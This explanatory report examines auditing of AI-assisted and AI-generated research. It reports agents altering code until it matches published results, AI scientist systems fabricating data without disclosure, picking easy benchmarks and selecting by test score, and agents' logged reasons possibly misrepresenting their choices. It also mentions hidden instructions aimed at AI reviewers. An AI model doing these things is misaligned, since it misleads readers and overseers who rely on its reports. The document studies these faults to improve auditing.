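These false-alarm rates may be overestimates, because some of the benchmark's tests and instructions are faulty. But the programs were much shorter than most replication packages. Dong was also the study's only author and relied on models for every rating. Dong cites other studies that found similar difficulties. In one, AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical scripts almost every time but flagged 17% to 50% of correct scripts. In another, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their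 code.

Dong also tested whether an auditor could tell that a reported result was wrong. A simple program traced each number in a report back to a results file and a run log. It caught all 49 reports in which these records disagreed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all of them. The model auditor caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of its objections rested on wrong calculations. It also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were meant to be clean, but eight of these flags were correct because Dong had accidentally introduced defects. Rerunning the code caught all but four of the 74 faulty reports, and in those four the change was smaller than the allowed tolerance.

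The model was worse at finding faults spread across many rows of data. It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcomes. These faults resemble the duplicated observations that the Institute's teams found and the mislabelled patients in the Duke case. A rule-based program caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. An agent should therefore run checks on the data as well as read it, although simple rules may not reveal shuffled outcomes either.

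### When the agent changes the package

An agent that can edit code can also make a failing package match the paper. Suppose the hospital script prints 81%, but the published figure is 84%. The agent leaves out very short stays, gets 84% and reports that it has reproduced the result. If the article describes this exclusion, the agent has restored a missing step. If it doesn't, the agent may only have found a filter that happens to give the published number, and a reader who sees only the verdict won't know that the original script printed 81%.

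Most repairs are much less suspicious. Xu and Yang list ten packages that their system repaired, mostly by installing missing commands, updating old syntax or skipping scripts that crashed. They count all ten as fully reproducible in the main text but mark one as only partly reproducible in the detailed list. If the other nine had counted as failures, the reproducibility rate for accessible packages would have fallen from 94.4% to about 91%, so the repairs barely changed the overall result. The system also left some papers unresolved when it could not safely determine which output belonged in a table.

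However, the system tries further fixes only when too few coefficients match, so it examines mismatches more closely than chance matches. People who check papers can do the same, but an agent can try many more changes in the same time.

Wu and colleagues offer a useful way to record such changes. Their guide has five levels of intervention, shown here with examples from the hospital study.

| Level | What the agent changed | Example |
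|---|---|---|
| I0 | Nothing | Runs the script as the README describes |
| I1 | The software environment | Installs a missing library |
| I2 | Paths, commands or their order | Replaces the first author's folder path |
| I3 | Settings or supporting code, without changing the analysis | Adds a small script that starts the old program |
| I4 | The method, model, measure or main data processing | Removes patients with short stays |

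An artifact that needs an I4 change cannot earn the "Functional" or "Reusable" badge. ArtifactCopilot logs the purpose and expected effect of each repair so that it cannot understate the change after seeing that the code works.

A low level does not guarantee that a repair is harmless. Choosing a different software version counts as I1, but a different version of R was enough to make about half of one study's main claims fail in the Institute's project. The agent should therefore record the results before and after every change, including small ones. A stricter protocol could work like this:

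1. Save the original package with its hash, run it unchanged and record what happens.
2. Hide the published results from the agent that makes the repairs, and have a separate program compare them with the output.
3. Save every change as its own Git commit before rerunning the code, with a reason and the passage in the article or README that supports it. Keep the failed attempts too, in a log that the agent cannot edit.
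4. Report whether the package worked unchanged, after technical repairs, or only after a change to the analysis. Ask the authors about any change to the analysis.

Dong's audit system, CrossAudit, has a few similar controls for code that another model is revising. It rejects edits outside the agreed files, flags deleted checks and skipped tests, and ties its verdict to the commit it examined.

Hiding the published results would make some honest repairs harder. Kraßnitzer could work out that he had to multiply some simulator results by four or eight only by comparing them with the paper. An agent may therefore need to see the published results later on. The log should record when it saw them, so that readers can treat any repairs made after that with more caution.

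In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) took five fully reproducible studies, introduced faults ranging from simple mistakes to missing parts of the analysis, and had automated systems try to repair them. A researcher can then compare each repair with the original code to check whether it restored the analysis or only the published number.

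## Which of these practices carry over to research produced by AI systems?

Most of the practices described so far assume human authors, who usually want their code to work, take months to produce a paper, and cannot be made to redo the research from the beginning. None of this holds for an AI scientist system. The table lists five differences and what each means for an auditor.

| Difference | Human practice that gains | Human practice that fails | What an auditor must add |
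|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system can log every run, including failed ones, at little cost | Looking for dropped analyses | Letting the author choose which runs to log | A log that the system cannot edit |
| It may optimise toward a score | Blinding and tests on new data | Reviews in which authors repair whatever evaluators notice | Test data that the system never sees |
| An auditor can rerun the whole research process | Robustness checks | Treating a rerun of the final code as enough | The prompts, agent software and model versions |
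| It writes papers faster than people can check them | Automatic checks and random samples | A committee that examines every artifact | A penalty for whoever submits a bad paper |
| Producer and auditor may use the same model | Reruns and rule-based checks | Counting any second reader as independent | A different model, tested on planted faults |

### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four faults, using an invented puzzle that the systems could not have seen in training. Each case is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the string is valid. The systems had to develop a method for telling valid strings from invalid ones.

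The first test was whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks when they had to pick four of 20 datasets, listed in random order under meaningless names. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list.

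To test for data leakage, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a sound method could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. They found no sign that either system had done so. However, in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own data, and four of those runs reported an accuracy above 97%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. Rerunning the final code would probably have reproduced these scores.

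The researchers also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one looked worse. Neither system systematically chose the one that looked better. When the instructions named a particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist sometimes reported a measure of its own instead of either one.

The most serious fault was in how the systems decided which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked from best to worst on all their scores. They then swapped the test scores so that the best candidate on the training and validation data had the worst test score. Researchers are supposed to choose candidates without looking at test scores, so the swap should have made no difference.

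| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This resembles publishing the best of 20 seeds, except that the software does it automatically and can try many more candidates. If scores vary as much as in the earlier seed example, the best of 1,000 runs would overstate performance by about 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for the best of 20.

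This can happen without any intent to deceive. The developers gave the selection step access to the test scores, and they could fix the fault by withholding them. An auditor who doesn't trust the developers can keep a separate test set that the system never receives, such as next year's patients in the hypothetical hospital study. The Institute of Medicine made a similar recommendation after the Duke case, and the advice suits AI systems even better because an auditor can control which data a program receives.

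The friendly exchange between authors and evaluators at conferences such as EuroSys carries over less well. An AI system that treats the evaluators' verdict as a score could keep changing the artifact until the complaints stop, whether or not the changes improve the research.

### What logs and code add to an audit

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault. They gave a Gemini model either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

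| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Average | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone barely helped this auditor. Adding logs and code raised its accuracy considerably, to 74%, but most of its flags could still be wrong when a fault is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a particular fault, the auditor would, at the average rates, flag 78 of them and 270 of the 900 papers without it, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. Each paper would also face all four tests, and if the auditor's mistakes on them were independent, about 77% of papers with no fault at all would receive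 at least one flag.

A current model would probably do better than the low-cost 2025 model in this experiment. But the auditor had advantages that a real one would lack. Its instructions described the fault it was looking for, and when the researchers planted a case of leakage, they changed the log to match. The experiment therefore shows how much an accurate log helps, but not how much of the gain came from the logs rather than the code, because the auditor always received them together.

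### Can an auditor trace each claim?

An auditor may find no fault in a claim simply because the system kept no record of where the claim came from. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* separates these cases from confirmed mismatches. It describes XCIENTIST, a system that stores the sources, design changes and runs behind its claims. The paper compares XCIENTIST's records with those of three other systems on three computing tasks.

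The audit checked up to three links for each claim: from the cited literature to the idea, from the idea to the code, and from the experiments to the conclusion. The second link broke in one early XCIENTIST design. The system was supposed to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its code replaced the model, so any score from that code was for a different method from the one proposed.

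| System | Links checked | Confirmed mismatches | Links the audit could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| Three other systems together | 344 | 14 (4%) | 172 (50%) |

These totals combine the results for all three tasks. XCIENTIST's main advantage was that its records were easier to check.

GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, then reexamined all 198 unverified links. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and left 28 unresolved. Of the mismatches, 34 came from the other three systems, which had only 14 in the first audit. An auditor who assumed unverified links were sound would have missed most of the mismatches now known. People also rechecked 20 selected links and changed six verdicts, all in the claim's favour, partly because they found records that were absent from the automated audit.

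The audit did not test whether the claims were true. It also started from claims that each system had accepted, so it was unlikely to find an experiment that a system ran and never mentioned. It did not repeat the research to see how much the rates vary, or test which part of XCIENTIST caused the difference. XCIENTIST's developers also designed the audit, so their comparison is better evidence about record-keeping than about which system does the most reliable research.

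### Why a full log is still weak evidence

Record-keeping used to take up researchers' unpaid time. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Zhou and Yu (2026) argue that AI tools can now do most of this work cheaply, though they did not measure the cost. In their workflow, every change is a Git commit, automatic checks log each file they reject, and anyone who overrules a check must record the reason. One project failed a test that the team had registered in advance, and the team stopped and withdrew the claim, as the workflow's rules required. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single laboratory with no control group.

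A complete log can still be too large to use. XCIENTIST's audit had a fixed budget, and a later search found support for two-thirds of the links the audit could not verify. Some of that support may have come from the web, but part of it was in records the audit had missed. A person reading the logs of hundreds of agent runs would probably miss far more.

Logs also have gaps. Zhou and Yu admit that their system records nothing if somebody pastes text directly into an outside model. Luo and colleagues say their auditor may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. They had to edit logs to plant some of their faults, and a dishonest operator could do the same to hide a fault. An attestation would expose later edits, but not runs outside the program making the record.

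The hardest problem is that an agent's written reasons may not match what it did. In the log of one of the Agent Laboratory runs with made-up data, the agent wrote that using such data would allow faster training or prototyping. The log was more informative than the paper, which mentioned neither the data nor the reason. But a language model generated that explanation, and it may not be the real cause of the choice. In the benchmark test, a single log would have shown the system choosing four datasets, perhaps with a sensible justification. Luo and colleagues discovered its habit of taking the first four only by shuffling the list and running the system hundreds of times.

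An auditor should therefore give more weight to files and program output than to an agent's account of its work. In XCIENTIST, an agent cannot complete a research stage by writing a progress summary, because a separate validator has to inspect the output. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar rule for peer review. The conference would run the code and generate the summary that reviewers read. Authors could improve the code or reply to criticism, but they could not edit the summary.

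### Rerunning the research as well as the code

An auditor can restart an AI scientist system from the beginning of a project with no memory of the results, and change one thing each time, which is impossible with a human team. Luo and colleagues shuffled the datasets and, separately, swapped the test scores. Both times, they learned what the system responded to without relying on its explanations.

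For the hospital study, an auditor could give the system the same question and data 50 times and count how often it finds a lead of about six points. If only three runs do, the published paper reports an unusually favorable result. The auditor could then shuffle the outcomes among the patients, so that the data no longer contain a real pattern to learn, and run the system again. If it still reports a successful new model, the success comes from the research process rather than the data.

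Repeating an analysis with 50 runs of one AI system is a stronger robustness check than most human papers receive. The large social-science project needed nearly 500 analysts to reexamine 100 studies. But the 50 runs are not equivalent to 50 independent analysts, because they share a model and its tendencies and may all make the same poor choice.

Ordinary replication packages also lack things the auditor would need, including the original prompt, the agent software and the exact version of every model. Even with all of these, the auditor may be unable to repeat the run. While studying The AI Scientist, Luo and colleagues had to replace the model that writes its code because the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer supported from August 2025.

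### What venues for AI-written papers require

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as first author and also used AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. Authors filled in two checklists, one adapted from NeurIPS and one about how much of each research stage the AI had done. Work that authors described as fully AI-driven made up 23% of the submissions but 15% of the accepted papers.

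The organisers ran two automatic checks on the text of every submission. A reference checker searched the web for each cited work and flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers. Some flags may have been false alarms, but many authors complained that their AI systems invented references. The other check looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted. Human authors may have written those instructions, so the two cases don't show that an AI system tried to cheat.

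Agents4Science also had an AI agent audit submitted code. Its *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the result, but Bianchi and colleagues give no totals. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of one accepted paper, says that the paper passed the audit.

According to Claw4S's *Make Agent4S Great Again*, the 2026 conference required authors to submit step-by-step instructions that an AI agent could execute, with a note of one to four pages, instead of an ordinary paper. An agent ran the instructions and scored the result, and human chairs made the final decision. Half the score was for whether the instructions ran and whether another agent could reproduce the results, so the faulty hospital script would earn full marks on that half. Scientific rigour counted for 20%.

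Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) produces economics papers without human guidance and publishes their code and data along with its failures. *Project APE* describes how the project scans code for fabricated data and tests whether papers replicate. The papers compete against published research in a tournament, and a paper that fails a check receives extra losses. The agents use public sources such as census data, according to SourcePulse's *ape-papers*, so an auditor can compare a package's data with the original. The project still warns readers not to base policy on its papers, because none has been peer reviewed.

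### When checking costs more than writing

Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* describes an analysis of 651 Project APE papers. Checking each one for 25 hours, as evaluators did at SC21, would take one person about nine years.

For human research, a check costs far less than the work behind the paper, but for research by AI systems it costs more. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 for a complete paper from The AI Scientist, while a check by the American Economic Association costs about $750. The $15 probably leaves out much of what a serious project would spend on computing, but even at ten times that price the check would cost more. Human authors who use AI also add to the number of papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports early estimates that detected use of generative AI is associated with 36% to 60% more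 preprints, although productive researchers may be more likely to use it.

Conferences could automatically rerun every paper's code and have people examine a random sample of papers. An AI system has no career to protect, so the penalty for failing would have to apply to the person or company that submitted the paper, for example a one-year ban on submissions.

### An auditor with the same blind spots

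If copies of the same model write and audit a paper, both may make the same mistake about a statistical test. Zhou and Yu therefore never let the agent that produced a file approve it, and they send work to models from other developers for review. Project APE uses Claude to write its papers and a Gemini model to judge the tournament.

An AI auditor from a different developer is not necessarily a good one. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave submissions an average score of 2.3 out of 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.2. Bianchi and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of human experts on the 79 best papers and found that GPT-5 differed from the experts by 0.9 points on average and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", though the human reviewer suspected selective reporting.

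One of the code audits from the Agents4Science conference contains an error that a second copy of the auditor might well have repeated. The *Code Audit Report* (2025), which Claude Code wrote in October, rated a submission as high risk. It correctly noted that the package had no results and no code for calculating the paper's statistics. But it also listed the code's calls to GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini as a critical fault, saying that these models did not exist. OpenAI had released all three by then, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's reviewers. The auditor had judged whether the models existed as of January 2025, nine months before the audit.

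An author could have corrected this in one sentence, but Agents4Science didn't allow replies. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, let authors reply when an agent audited 36 papers. Human reviewers approved 20 of the issues the agent raised, and the authors' clarifications and repairs helped close all 20, although some results remained unverified. Conferences for AI-written papers could also allow replies, provided they test any repaired code on data the system has not seen.

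Simple programs are useful because they don't share a language model's blind spots. A script can look up whether a model exists, compare a data file with its source, or check that a table matches the program's output. For faults that require judgement, the organisers should plant known errors in papers from the same system and measure how many the auditor finds. Otherwise they can't tell whether a clean report means the paper is sound.

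### Formal proofs are different

In mathematics, rechecking a proof can establish the result itself. People or AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used.

Most of the difficulties in auditing AI research then disappear. A proof is no weaker if the system failed 10,000 times before finding it, and nobody needs the log or the agent's reasons. The kernel is not a language model, so it does not have the author's blind spots, and it can check thousands of proofs with no loss of accuracy.

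Someone must still check that the formal statement means what the paper says. Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem surprise (n : Nat) : n - (n + 1) = 0 := by omega
```

Lean defines subtraction on `Nat`, the natural numbers, to stop at zero, so a calculation that would ordinarily give −1 gives 0. A paper would be wrong to present a correct proof of that result as a fact about ordinary subtraction. A statement can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other. Reviewers should also check the list of axioms, since an author can add an unproved claim as an axiom.

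In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Lean's kernel checks those proofs, so mathematicians can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter. The manuscripts without formal proofs need ordinary refereeing, and OpenAI has said they could contain errors.

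The hospital study has no equivalent check. Lean could verify that a formula for accuracy is correct, or even that a program implements it, but not that a patient with no follow-up record stayed out of hospital.
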